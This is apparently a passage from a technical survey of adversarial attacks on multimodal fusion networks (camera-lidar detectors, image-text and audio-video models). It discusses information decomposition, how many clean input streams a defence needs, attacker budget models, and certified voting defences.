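$$I(Y; X_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(Y; X_2) = R + U_2.$$

Subtracting $I(Y; X_1)$ from the total shows that losing stream 2 costs $U_2 + S$. Only the redundant part is safe whichever stream fails.

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) illustrates the pure cases with binary streams. In the exclusive-or example, the answer is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The last two columns of the table follow from the definitions.

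| Streams | Information about the answer | Left after losing one stream | Effect of one false stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the answer | 1 bit, redundant | 1 bit | The copies disagree, but either could be false |
| Each holds half the answer | 2 bits, unique | 1 bit | Wrong answer, with no sign of a fault |
| Exclusive-or | 1 bit, synergistic | 0 bits | Wrong answer, with no sign of a fault |

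In the exclusive-or case, flipping either bit flips the answer. All four pairs of bits are valid inputs, so a defence cannot detect the flip.

The three equations do not uniquely determine the four parts, as *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out, so researchers need a further definition. Griffith and Koch object that the original definition assigns one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy to the streams that each hold half the answer. The choice of definition does not affect how much information is lost with a stream, which is one bit in that example.

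Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, use the definition

$$U_1 = \min_q I_q(X_1; Y \mid X_2).$$

Here $q$ ranges over all joint distributions that preserve each stream's relation to the answer but may change how the streams relate to each other. In the exclusive-or case, neither input bit alone gives any information about the answer, so $q$ can make the answer independent of the pair. The minimum is then zero, and the full bit of information counts as synergy.

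They estimated that about 75% of the information in VQAv2, the set of questions about photographs, was synergistic, because its designers paired the same question with different images that have different answers. In CMU-MOSEI, the sentiment task, 0.49 of the 0.82 bits of information were unique to the text. By these estimates, losing the text would remove 0.53 bits, while losing the other stream would remove only 0.07.

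Trained models behaved much as the formula predicts. The drop in performance when a stream was missing correlated at 0.8 with the model's unique information from that stream. Where the unique information was close to zero, the drop still correlated at 0.73 with synergy, but at only 0.01 with redundancy.

With three or more streams, the decomposition is harder to use. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that this two-stream definition does not extend to a general decomposition whose parts are never negative. The amount of synergy also becomes a poor guide to robustness. Griffith and Koch argue that if a third stream copies one of the two exclusive-or bits, there is still one bit of synergy. But the answer can now be recovered even if one of the two copies is lost. The sets of streams that determine the answer are a more useful guide.

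### Counting clean streams

If each clean stream alone determines the answer, a network needs $m + 1$ streams to tolerate $m$ missing ones, so that at least one always remains.

False streams are harder to tolerate. Suppose a car has only a camera and a lidar, and an attacker may replace either input with anything. The camera image $c_0$ shows an empty road and the lidar scan $l_1$ shows a car. This input can arise in two worlds:

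- In world A, a car is ahead. The lidar is correct, and the attacker has replaced the camera image with $c_0$.
- In world B, the road is empty. The camera is correct, and the attacker has replaced the lidar scan with $l_1$.

The network receives $(c_0, l_1)$ in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. If it instead chooses at random, reporting a car with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ in world A and $1 - p$ in world B, so in the worse world it is right at most half the time. More data or a better training loss can only change which world it gets wrong.

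The same argument works for $2m$ streams if half of them indicate a car and half an empty road. With $2m + 1$ streams, at least $m + 1$ are clean and give the right answer, so they outvote the false ones even if all $m$ false streams agree. Detecting a fault without correcting it takes only $m + 1$ streams, because at least one is clean and will disagree with any wrong answer from the others.

| Faulty streams | Streams needed if they are missing | To detect that some are false | To correct false ones |
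|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

These counts apply only if at most $m$ streams are false. If more are false, agreement between streams is weak evidence that they are correct. Yeon and colleagues note that image and text can also be highly redundant when an attacker coordinates them.

### When one stream is not enough

Control theorists have generalized this result to linear systems in which each sensor may reveal only part of the state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) calls a system $s$-sparse observable if its state can still be determined after removing any $s$ sensors. Without noise, exact recovery from attacks on $k$ sensors is possible if and only if the system is $2k$-sparse observable, according to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015). Recovery is impossible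 once half the sensors are under attack because, as in the two-worlds argument, several states can produce the same measurements (*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, 2014).

To tolerate one false stream, a network needs inputs that still determine the answer after any two streams are removed. Suppose two kitchen actions sound identical but differ in their video frames and their motion. If the network receives the frames of one action, the motion of the other and the shared sound, either the frames or the motion could be false, and the sound doesn't show which because it fits both actions.

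Yang and colleagues trained networks on every combination of clean streams, and the results roughly show how close their tasks come to meeting this condition. The table gives precision for cars of medium difficulty and accuracy in percent for the other tasks.

| Task | All three streams | Any two streams | Any one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (KITTI) | 93.5 | 90.4 to 93.2 | 87.0 to 92.9 |
| Sentiment (CMU-MOSI) | 79.8 | 69.8 to 78.6 | 59.3 to 75.2 |
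| Actions (EPIC-Kitchens) | 30.2 | 21.9 to 25.6 | 12.1 to 19.0 |

A network must score well with two streams to tolerate a missing one, and with only one stream to correct an arbitrary false one. The car task nearly meets both conditions, but the action task meets neither.

The scores are a guide rather than a strict limit, because the streams in real recordings also share details that do not identify the answer. For example, the timing of a knife stroke may match the sound to the correct video even if the sound does not reveal what the knife is cutting. An attacker who can choose any replacement could match the timing too.

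### What escapes the limit

The two-worlds argument assumes that the attacker can replace an entire stream. If the attacker can only make small changes, the input $(c_0, l_1)$ is ambiguous only when $c_0$ is within the attacker's budget of a real image of a blocked road and $l_1$ is within the budget of a real scan of an empty one. With a budget of 16 levels out of 256, an attacker cannot make a black car look like pale tarmac. The attacked image may still be enough to determine the answer, and if so, the network fails because of how it was trained, not because information is missing.

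The limit can still apply when an attacker makes only a small change to the image, if the camera branch is fragile. If that change can give the branch the features of any other scene, the fusion step faces the same ambiguity as if the attacker had replaced the image. The odd-one-out method leaves its branches fragile, so its fusion step needs most of the streams to be clean. Hardening the branches reduces the range of false features an attacker can produce, which could make a correct answer possible even with two streams.

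Knowing that one branch is harder to corrupt also helps. If an attacker cannot falsify the lidar, world B is impossible, and the network should trust the lidar whenever the two sensors disagree, though this rule fails if the attacker can falsify the lidar after all.

Prior knowledge can make one world more likely than the other. If 90% of attacks target the camera, trusting the lidar gives the right answer in about 90% of attacks that cause a disagreement, though an attacker who discovers the rule will target the lidar instead. Knowledge about the scene is harder to exploit. If earlier frames showed a car 20 metres ahead, it cannot have vanished a tenth of a second later. The system can also slow its own vehicle instead of choosing between the worlds, but an attacker could then stop that vehicle at will.

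### What exclusion must lose

Yang and colleagues use oracles to measure how much performance drops when the corrupted input is detected perfectly and excluded. Excluding the camera lowers precision for cars from 93.5 to 90.4, a relative loss of only 3%, but excluding the video frames lowers accuracy on kitchen actions from 30.2% to 21.9%, a relative loss of 27%.

In the decomposition, the gap reflects the unique and synergistic information lost with the stream. In the kitchen results, removing the video frames lowers accuracy on nouns from 42.1% to 31.4% but on verbs only from 59.0% to 55.8%, which suggests that the information lost with the frames mainly helps to identify objects. Removing motion instead of the frames lowers verb accuracy more, to 50.0%.

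An oracle is also a trained network, so it can score lower than its inputs allow. On the sentiment task, the oracle for attacks on video, which uses sound and text, scores 73.4%, but a network that uses text alone scores 75.2%. A perfectly trained network would never do worse with an extra clean stream, so part of the measured gap comes from imperfect training.

If an attacker can replace the stream completely, the gap for a perfect learner applies to every defence, because the attacker can send a blank image that contains no information about the scene. If the attacker can make only small changes, the gap applies only to defences that exclude the stream. The attacked image still contains most of the original, so a defence that uses it can outperform the oracle.

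This happened in the experiments on kitchen actions. Under attacks transferred from single-stream classifiers, the odd-one-out and gated networks both beat the oracles for all three streams, the odd-one-out network by 1.5 to 2.6 points. These attacks were weak, and neither network beat the oracle under the main white-box attack, but the results still show that the oracle is not an upper bound on robustness in general. Yang and colleagues call it an empirical upper bound, but elsewhere limit the claim to methods that do not learn robust features.

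### Swapping the content of one, two or three streams

The Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark, which showed that models rely heavily on text, also tests them with two or three false streams. Al Nazi and colleagues built it around 27 objects and events, which people recognised from video, sound or text alone between 93% and 95% of the time. Each clean stream therefore comes close to determining the answer on its own.

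The test has 255 questions that require a model to recognise the subject and recall a fact about it. Each question appears with all eight combinations of clean and swapped streams, in both real and AI-generated recordings, which makes 4,080 test cases. Every swapped stream shows another subject, chosen independently. The model chooses from the correct answer, three answers that would be correct for other subjects, and an option to abstain.

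The table gives the average accuracy of ten models on the generated recordings, without step-by-step reasoning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

| Clean streams | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| All three | 90.0 |
| Video and text | 89.3 |
| Sound and text | 83.9 |
| Video and sound | 70.5 |
| Text only | 79.6 |
| Video only | 68.7 |
| Sound only | 36.4 |
| None (abstaining is usually correct) | 52.6 |

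Even a simple majority vote would lose some accuracy if one of three streams were swapped. If a system recognised each clean stream 94% of the time, with independent errors, at least two of three clean streams would be right in about 99% of cases. With one stream swapped, both remaining streams would be right in about 88%. A vote that weights all streams equally would lose about the same amount whichever stream was swapped, so the unevenness of the models' drop is more informative than its average of 9 points.

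The results with two swapped streams are consistent with the counting limit, under which one clean stream cannot outvote two false ones, because the false streams usually show different subjects and so do not form a majority. The answer options provide the missing evidence. If the video shows a dog, the sound is a bell and the text describes thunder, the correct answer for a dog may be the only option that fits any of the streams. People judged that the evidence supported an answer in at least 96% of these cases.

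Al Nazi and colleagues removed the answer options for two versions of the Qwen3-Omni model. This lowered accuracy from about 90% to 66% when all streams were clean, and from about 66% to about 6% when two streams were swapped. A model that picked one of the three streams at random and then answered as well as on clean inputs would score about 22%. The models may have scored lower than that partly because they sometimes declined to answer, which is reasonable when three streams contradict each other.

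The models often failed to abstain when they lacked evidence. With all three streams swapped, people abstained in about 98% of cases, while the models' abstention rates on the generated recordings ranged from 15% for VideoLLaMA2 to 81% for Gemini 2.0. When two streams were false, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made Gemini 2.0 more accurate on clean inputs but reduced its accuracy from 82% to 53% when all three streams were swapped.

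These swaps replace an entire stream, but the new content is not chosen to be as harmful as possible. They test whether a model uses redundant information, and a model that fails them is unlikely to withstand an attacker who can choose the content.

### Experiments that vary the shared information

No published study appears to vary how much information the streams share while measuring robustness to attacks on one of them. The odd-one-out network has higher detection rates on KITTI than on EPIC-Kitchens, which suggests that redundancy helps, but the two tasks also differ in data, networks and number of possible answers.

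Yang and colleagues' experiment with frames from the same video comes closer. With averaging, an attack on one frame lowered performance by 25.5 points with two frames, 11.0 with three, 7.3 with four and 6.5 with five. The largest improvement came with the third frame, which is also the first to allow a clean majority. But each added frame also dilutes the attacked frame's influence on the average, so the clean majority may not be the reason.

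Other studies vary the shared information without an attacker. In *BioSync*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026) simulated data from wearable sensors. In some datasets the outcome depended on a single factor that every sensor measured, and in another it depended only on interactions between sensors. They also tested noisy and missing sensors, but apparently as a separate question. Yarici and AlRegib kept the data fixed and changed the network. Strengthening each branch reduced the damage from random noise in one branch's features, and it helped more as the noise increased.

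Liang and colleagues generate synthetic data from one hidden vector that both streams contain and a private one for each stream, then let the label depend on a chosen mixture of the three. Researchers could use this setup to test how shared information affects robustness by adding a third stream, training each defence at several levels of sharing, and attacking one stream with both small changes and complete replacement. They could then compare the results with an oracle at each level. If a defence fell well short of the oracle even when every stream contained the complete answer, the shortfall would come from its training. If it stayed close to the oracle as sharing decreased, the drop in performance would come mainly from the missing information.

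The same experiment could test whether exclusion loses its advantage over hardened branches when the streams share little information, as the argument about oracle gaps implies. It could also add details that the streams share but that are irrelevant to the label. If those details improved detection of the attacked stream, the odd-one-out network would have to be comparing streams, because the details would not make a trace of the attack within a single stream easier to detect.

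## Whether the attacker is confined to one input

The number of clean streams a network needs depends on how many streams an attacker can change. Most defences described so far assume that only one stream is under attack.

### Three attackers

Let $\epsilon_i$ be the largest change an attacker may make to stream $i$, and let $a_i = \|\delta_i\| / \epsilon_i$ be the share of that limit the attacker uses. Three kinds of attacker differ in the shares they may choose:

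- A single-source attacker changes one stream, with $a_i \le 1$, and leaves the rest alone.
- An attacker with a shared budget divides it among the streams. The shares may add linearly, so that $\sum_i a_i \le 1$, or in the Euclidean way, so that $\sum_i a_i^2 \le 1$.
- An all-source attacker may use the full limit on every stream, so each $a_i$ can reach 1.

An attacker with a shared budget can carry out any single-source attack, and an all-source attacker can carry out any shared-budget attack. A network that resists every all-source attack therefore resists the other two kinds.

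Suppose attacking the camera at its full limit lowers a detector's score by 3, and attacking the lidar at its full limit lowers it by 4. If each effect is proportional to the fraction of the limit used and the effects add up, an attack that uses a fraction $a_1$ of the camera limit and $a_2$ of the lidar limit lowers the score by $3a_1 + 4a_2$.

| Attacker | Best shares (camera, lidar) | Fall in score |
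|---|---|---|
| Single-source | 0, 1 | 4 |
| Shared budget, linear | 0, 1 | 4 |
| Shared budget, Euclidean | 0.6, 0.8 | 5 |
| All-source | 1, 1 | 7 |

With a linear budget, splitting the attack gains nothing, because budget moved from the lidar to the camera has less effect. An even split lowers the score by only 3.5. Small changes take up little of a Euclidean budget, so the attacker can use 60% of one stream's limit and 80% of the other's. For sensitivities $s_i$, the largest falls in score are $\max_i s_i$ for the single-source and linear-budget attackers, $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$ for the Euclidean attacker and $\sum_i s_i$ for the all-source attacker. With four equally sensitive streams, the Euclidean attacker does twice as much damage as the single-source attacker, and the all-source attacker does four times as much.

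*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* studies an attacker who splits a budget between two types of change to a single image. It proves that, against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of norm-limited noise is no stronger than choosing the more harmful kind. A nonlinear network trained on CIFAR10 came close to this, with 61.1% accuracy when the attacker chose one kind and 58.0% when the attacker could mix them. Letting the attacker mix noise with small rotations and shifts, instead of choosing one or the other, lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits.

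Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed an attack that splits a budget across separate streams. Stream $m$ gets a share $w_m$, with the shares adding up to 1, and the streams they estimate to be most vulnerable get larger shares. They tested the attack on four adversarially trained networks for the CMU-MOSEI sentiment task, where it lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 8.1 points more than equal shares did. Their formula can give one of three streams at most about 79% of the budget, so a more concentrated attack might do more damage.

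### Exchange rates between budgets

Dividing each change by its limit removes the units, but someone must first choose the limits. That choice determines how many metres of lidar error count as equal to one level of pixel brightness or to one replaced word, and no natural rule settles it.

If the designer in the linear example raises the camera's limit from 16 pixel levels to 24, the camera's effect grows from 3 to 4.5, and the camera becomes the more damaging stream to attack, although the network is the same. The falls in the table become 4.5, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5.

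Papers differ widely in how they match the size of an attack on one input to the size of an attack on another. For their sentiment task, Yang and colleagues allowed a change of 8/256 per pixel, 0.8 per sound value or one word per sentence. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) allowed 2/255 per pixel or one character of text. Zhou, Wu and colleagues set the strength of each camera and radar attack separately, for example by choosing the size of a blur filter. Their finding that camera attacks do more harm therefore applies only to the strengths they chose.

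Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set their limits as a fraction of feature size. This puts video, sound and text on one scale, but the scale depends on the network, so attackers held to the same fraction on two networks may differ greatly in how much they can alter the original recording.

In text, replacing one word can also change the correct answer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which 56.5% of attacks that replaced words or parts of words changed the meaning of the sentence. In their own attacks, they changed single characters instead, and in some tests they ruled out changes that create a new English word.

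One reasonable choice is to set the limits so that each single-stream network loses the same amount of accuracy. Evaluators can also repeat the shared-budget attack at several exchange rates and report whether their conclusions change.

### Why excluding a stream can fail abruptly

The odd-one-out car detector has four fusion networks, each of which leaves out at most one stream. If an attacker changes both the camera image and the lidar depth map, every fusion network receives at least one false stream, so no choice of weights can produce an answer from clean data alone.

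With three streams, the median estimate is more accurate than the average when one stream is false, but it can be less accurate when two are. If all three estimate a distance of 20 metres and one estimate is changed to 80, the median stays at 20 while the average rises to 40. If two are changed to 80, the median jumps to 80 while the average rises only to 60.

Exclusion also gives an attacker a reason to split a budget across streams. Suppose an attacker must use 40% of a stream's limit to make that stream's branch output "empty road". A single-source attacker who perturbs the camera up to its full limit fails, because the detector excludes the camera. An attacker with a linear shared budget can use 40% on the camera and 40% on the lidar depth map, and the two false streams then outvote the clean one. If adversarial training of the branches raised the required share to 60%, the shared-budget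 attacker could no longer falsify two streams, but an all-source attacker still could.

The method would need at least five streams to tolerate two false ones, by the $2m + 1$ rule. With five streams, it would also need 16 fusion networks if it used one for each way of leaving out zero, one or two streams. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that handling attacks on several streams would require scaling up both the fusion design and its training.

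### The case for assuming one attacked stream

Yang and colleagues argue that several streams rarely fail at once, particularly if the physical sensors are not coupled. Attacks on different sensors also tend to require different skills. In the 48 driving studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, camera attacks mostly used physical objects or markings, and often needed no knowledge of the network's internals. Lidar and radar attacks more often relied on specialized signal equipment and full knowledge of the network.

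Cao and colleagues point out that combining stickers against the camera with a laser against the lidar would be more expensive, easier to notice and hard to synchronize. *Navigating Threats* also notes the added cost and complexity of using two attacks together.

For similar reasons, *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) attacks only the camera image of AVOD, the camera-lidar detector from earlier sections. It describes an attacker limited to the camera as less powerful and more realistic than one who can also alter the lidar data.

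### The case against it

A single physical object can affect several sensors at once, so an attacker doesn't need to synchronize separate attacks on them. Cao and colleagues optimized the shape of objects such as traffic cones so that both camera and lidar would fail to detect them. In simulated images and lidar scans based on real driving scenes, the objects went undetected more than 90% of the time. A 3D-printed version went undetected by a real lidar in 107 of 108 frames, and by both sensors at 85% to 90% of positions in a miniature test. In a driving simulator, a vehicle running the Apollo driving software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

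The attacks assumed full knowledge of the detector, but objects designed for one fusion method still worked on others about 75% of the time. According to *Safety in Embodied AI*, later researchers used one object to attack camera, lidar and radar together. Khan and colleagues note that most attacks on fusion systems use physical objects, which makes these attacks relatively accessible. Attacking two sensors may therefore take less equipment than attacking the lidar alone.

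Digital inputs often share a source too. Someone who uploads a video controls the picture, the sound and often the caption. In a car, software usually aligns the sensors' data before fusion, so an alignment fault can affect how every stream fits with the others.

In the running example, an experimenter can alter the colour image while keeping the camera-based stereo depth map fixed, but a physical attack on the camera could change both. The lidar would then be the one stream that disagrees with the other two. An attacker who can edit the vehicle's internal data may also be able to alter more than one stream.

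The assumption that an attacker can corrupt only one input stream is most plausible when the streams come from separate devices, the attacker cannot place objects in the scene, and no single person supplies all the data. Few applications clearly meet all three conditions.

### Defences that faced several attacked streams

Nobody appears to have published a test of the odd-one-out network with two streams attacked at once. Tests of other defences suggest that a defence against attacks on one stream sometimes also protects against attacks on several.

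Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained four networks on attacks against video alone, then attacked video, sound and text together. Accuracy averaged 59.9%, compared with 61.3% after training on attacks against all three streams and zero without adversarial training. Video was the most vulnerable stream, which may explain why training on video attacks alone worked almost as well. This defence did not fail abruptly when the attack extended beyond video, but it makes the network more robust instead of excluding a stream.

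Image–text models show a larger gap. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares TeCoA, which trains CLIP's image encoder on attacked photographs, with the paper's own method, MMCoA, which trains both encoders by matching attacked images to clean text and attacked text to clean images. MMCoA therefore trains the model against attacks on either stream, but never on an example with both attacked. The table gives accuracy in percent.

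| Dataset and model | Clean | Image attacked | Text attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original CLIP | 59.16 | 0.79 | 13.65 | 1.80 |
| ImageNet, TeCoA | 63.29 | 41.47 | 15.84 | 11.96 |
| ImageNet, MMCoA | 67.79 | 46.58 | 41.34 | 30.02 |
| CIFAR100, TeCoA | 80.01 | 60.71 | 56.96 | 44.34 |
| CIFAR100, MMCoA | 81.51 | 59.50 | 75.38 | 55.13 |

On ImageNet, attacking the text alone caused most of the damage to TeCoA, so the main problem was the unprotected text encoder rather than the simultaneous attack. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, attacking both streams caused clearly more damage than attacking either one alone. The text attack mostly replaced words in the class names, which an outsider usually cannot edit.

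The attack on both streams was also weaker than it could have been. Original CLIP scored higher with both streams attacked than with only the image attacked, so an attacker with access to both could have lowered the score further by leaving the text unchanged. The researchers combined an image attack with a separate text attack, and the two apparently interfered. The last column is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and perhaps a loose one.

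Abad Rocamora and colleagues found a similar gap when attacking text alone. When an attacker could change one character, a version of CLIP with both its image and text encoders hardened was 18.7 points more accurate at sorting news stories than one with only its image encoder hardened.

*The Security-Safety Continuum of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that cleaning the inputs gave limited protection against coordinated attacks. With the best combination, image compression and a grammar checker, accuracy at matching images to text was only about 50%.

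### Robustness or a higher cost

A defence makes an attack harder if success requires a larger change, more streams, more knowledge or more computation than before. It makes the network robust to a particular attacker only if nothing that attacker can do succeeds. The same defence can make the network robust to some attackers and only make attacks harder for others. In the linear example, a detector with a margin of 4.5 is robust to the single-source attacker and to an attacker with the linear shared budget. The Euclidean attacker can defeat it, and so can an all-source attacker who uses about 64% of each limit.

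Park and colleagues' attacks on AVOD needed much more distortion to create a false vehicle than to hide a real one. Hiding a vehicle succeeded 94% of the time, with a typical distortion of about 0.28 per pixel. Creating a false one succeeded 89% of the time but took a distortion of more than 1.3. They attribute this difference partly to the detector's reliance on lidar. When they paired images with lidar data from other scenes, 91% of boxes were still correct when judged against the lidar data. The lidar probably increased the distortion needed to create false vehicles, but it did not prevent them.

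Park and colleagues also tested detectors trained with Kim and Ghosh's MaxSSN loss, which prepares a network for random noise in one stream. The success rate for hiding vehicles fell only to 87%, or 80% with the latent ensemble layer added, compared with 63% after adversarial training. Their attack penalized large changes instead of setting a fixed limit, and they did not report the distortion needed against each defence, so the success rates don't fully measure how much harder each defence made the attack.

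An evaluation that could distinguish robustness from a higher cost would include the following:

1. All three attackers, each with a range of budgets, and several exchange rates for the shared budget.
2. Adaptive losses that target any detector, gate or repair step as well as the prediction, and that optimize the changes to all attacked streams together.
3. Separate results for each stream and each combination of streams, because an average can hide one fragile input.
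4. Accuracy on clean data, to show what the defence gives up.
5. Single-stream networks under the same attacks, to show whether fusion helps at all.
6. An oracle that leaves out the attacked streams.

If accuracy stays close to the oracle's as the attacks get stronger, the defence is robust to that attacker within the tested range. If accuracy collapses, but at a larger attack budget than for an undefended network, the defence makes the attack harder without stopping it. When an attacker changes every stream, the oracle has no clean input left, so the best adversarially trained single-stream network is a fairer comparison.

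Few published studies come close to this standard. Yang and colleagues report clean accuracy, results for each stream, single-stream networks and oracles, but they tested only the single-source attacker and did not use a loss aimed at their detector. Tian and Xu attacked sound and image separately and together, and their single-stream networks also serve as oracles. However, they tested their defence only with a weak one-step attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues included a shared budget but no oracle or single-stream network. Zhou, Bai and colleagues used a coordinated attack on both streams for image–text retrieval, but combined two separate attacks in their classification tests.

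Most driving studies do not attack more than one sensor. Of the 48 that Khan and colleagues reviewed, seven targeted fusion systems, and four of those seven attacked more than one sensor. No published study appears to meet all six requirements.

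## What can be proved about a model with corrupted inputs

The evidence for most of the defences in earlier sections comes from tests with PGD, and adaptive attacks have often broken defences that passed their inventors' own tests. A certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model provably answers correctly under every such attack. It is a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound.

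### Voting over small samples

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, certify models with several input streams by showing the model only a small part of each stream at a time. They treat a stream as a list of elements, such as pixels or video frames, and let the attacker change up to $r_i$ elements of stream $i$ in any way. The method has four steps:

1. Draw $k_i$ of the $n_i$ elements of each stream at random, independently of the other streams, and blank out the rest.
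2. Run the model on this sample and record its answer as one vote.
3. Repeat many times and output the answer with the most votes.
4. Certify the answer if its lead is large enough.

The required lead depends on $q$, the chance that a sample avoids every changed element:

$$q = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

A sample that avoids the changed elements looks the same before and after the attack, so its vote stays the same. In the worst case, all the other samples, a share of $1 - q$, switch from the winning answer $A$ to the runner-up $B$. The winner then loses $1 - q$ of the vote and the runner-up gains as much. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the answer is therefore safe if

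$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1 - q),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two answers' shares of the vote over all possible samples. If the attack touches 20% of samples, for example, the winner must lead by at least 40 percentage points.

The proof applies to the voting model, not the original network. Engineers also have to train the network on inputs that are mostly blanked out, because an ordinary network does poorly when so little of the input remains.

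### Why the guarantee stops at a few frames

Wang and colleagues tested the method on RAVDESS, recordings of actors speaking with one of seven emotions. Each clip lasts 3.6 seconds and contains 108 image frames and 79,380 sound values. Each sample kept 5 of the frames and 1,000 of the sound values.

If the attacker changes 8 elements in each stream, a sample avoids the changed images with probability 0.675 and the changed sound values with probability 0.904. The probability of avoiding both is the product, $q = 0.610$, which gives a required lead of 0.779. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of changes.

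| Changes in each stream | $q$ | Required lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.784 | 0.432 |
| 8 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| 9 | 0.572 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.927 |
| 12 | 0.471 | 1.058 |

The experimenters drew only 100 samples per clip, so they had to allow for sampling error. They required 99.9% confidence across the seven emotions. Even if all 100 votes agree, standard confidence bounds show only that $p_A$ is at least $(0.001/7)^{1/100} = 0.915$ and that $p_B$ is at most 0.085. The largest lead provable from 100 votes is therefore 0.831.

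This explains why the reported certified accuracy was above 40% with 8 changes in each stream but zero with 10. By this calculation, a clip needs at least 99 matching votes out of 100 to be certified with 8 changes, and no clip can be certified with 9. More votes would help only slightly, because the required lead exceeds 1 with 12 changes, so even unlimited votes could not certify a clip beyond 11.

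The same formula applies to an attack on one stream if the other is unchanged. With 100 unanimous votes, the guarantee then covers changes to 10 image frames (about a third of a second of video) or 42 sound values (about 2 milliseconds).

The required lead also depends on the type of change. An attacker who deletes elements leaves no false ones behind, so samples of the shortened clip contain only genuine data, and the required lead is $1 - q$ instead of $2(1 - q)$. Added elements dilute the genuine ones without removing any. The table shows the required lead for 10 changes in each stream, calculated from the theorem, next to the reported certified accuracy.

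| Attack | Required lead | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing elements | 0.927 | 0% |
| Adding elements | 0.782 | Above 40% |
| Deleting elements | 0.463 | Above 60% |

### Sampling each stream separately

The experimenters compared MMCert with randomised ablation, an earlier certification method for single images. To apply it here, they merged both streams into one list and sampled 3,000 elements from it. This kept about 3.8% of the sound, three times as much as MMCert did, so each false sound value appeared in more of the samples. With 8 changes in each stream, $q$ falls to 0.54 and the required lead rises to 0.92, which is too large to prove with 100 votes, so randomised ablation certified none of the clips.

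The second test used KITTI Road, where a network uses a colour image and a depth image to mark the drivable road. Wang and colleagues trained on 231 scenes and tested on 58. They certified each pixel's label separately, with a correction that keeps the chance of even one false certificate in an image below 0.1%. MMCert had higher certified scores than randomised ablation for every combination of attack sizes they tried, both for pixel accuracy and for the overlap between the predicted and true road.

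Each image has 465,750 pixels, and the main setting sampled 9,000 from the colour image and 1,000 from the depth image. For attacks this small,

$$q \approx \exp\!\Big(-\frac{r_1 k_1 + r_2 k_2}{465{,}750}\Big).$$

Since $q$ must exceed one half, even unlimited votes could not certify a label against more than 35 changed colour pixels. If the colour image is clean, the limit is 322 changed depth pixels, and both limits cover only a tiny part of a road scene.

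The formula also explains an experiment that kept the total sample at 10,000 pixels but varied how it was split between the colour and depth streams. If the attacker changes the same number of pixels in each image, only the total matters, and the tested splits performed about equally well. If the attacker can change four times as many depth pixels as colour pixels, a sample of 9,000 colour and 1,000 depth pixels tolerates nearly twice as many changes as an even split. A designer who knows which stream is more exposed should therefore sample less of it.

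By the same formula, randomised ablation has the same $q$ as MMCert when both images have the same number of changed pixels. Its lower scores in that case must come from less reliable votes. Wang and colleagues point out that merging the streams makes the number of elements from each vary between samples, which makes training and prediction less stable.

### When a whole stream is false

If each sample includes elements from every stream and an attacker replaces the entire camera image, every sample contains false data. Then $q$ is zero and the required lead is 2, but a lead cannot exceed 1. This sampling method therefore gives no guarantee against the replacement of a whole stream, however many votes the system collects.

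A guarantee against whole-stream replacement needs some votes that the false stream cannot influence. The simplest way to get them is to train a separate model on each stream and give each model one vote. A false stream can then take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. With $m$ false streams, the answer is safe if

$$\text{lead} > 2m.$$

With three streams and one corrupted, the lead must exceed 2 votes, so all three models must give the same answer on the clean input. A two-to-one vote has a lead of 1, and an attacker who controls one of the two majority streams can reverse it.

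The same rule works for numbers if the system outputs the median. Suppose three models estimate the distance to a car as 19, 20 and 22 metres. Whichever estimate an attacker replaces, the median stays between the other two, so it lies between 19 and 22. If the true distance is 20 metres, the error cannot exceed 2 metres. As with votes, the guarantee holds only if all three clean estimates are acceptable.

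While the system is running, a unanimous vote among the three models also shows that the clean input would have produced the same answer, provided at most one stream is false, because at least two of the votes must be genuine. But an attacker can always break the unanimity. The system would still give that answer by two votes to one, but it could not tell this case from one in which the clean vote was already split.

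Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) prove a general version of this rule, with an adjustment for ties, in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*. They divide the input features among many small models so that no two models share a feature. Their motivating example is a network of sensors owned by different parties. An attacker who controls one sensor may falsify its readings throughout the training data as well as at test time, but those readings affect only one model. None of the other certificates in this section covers corrupted training data.

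The method was tested on weather records with 128 features, where a prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the true temperature. With 21 models, 76.1% of predictions were correct, and the median guarantee covered 4 corrupted features. Accuracy was 85.3% in a setting where the median guarantee covered 1 feature. Certifying a prediction took about 0.1 milliseconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than randomised ablation.

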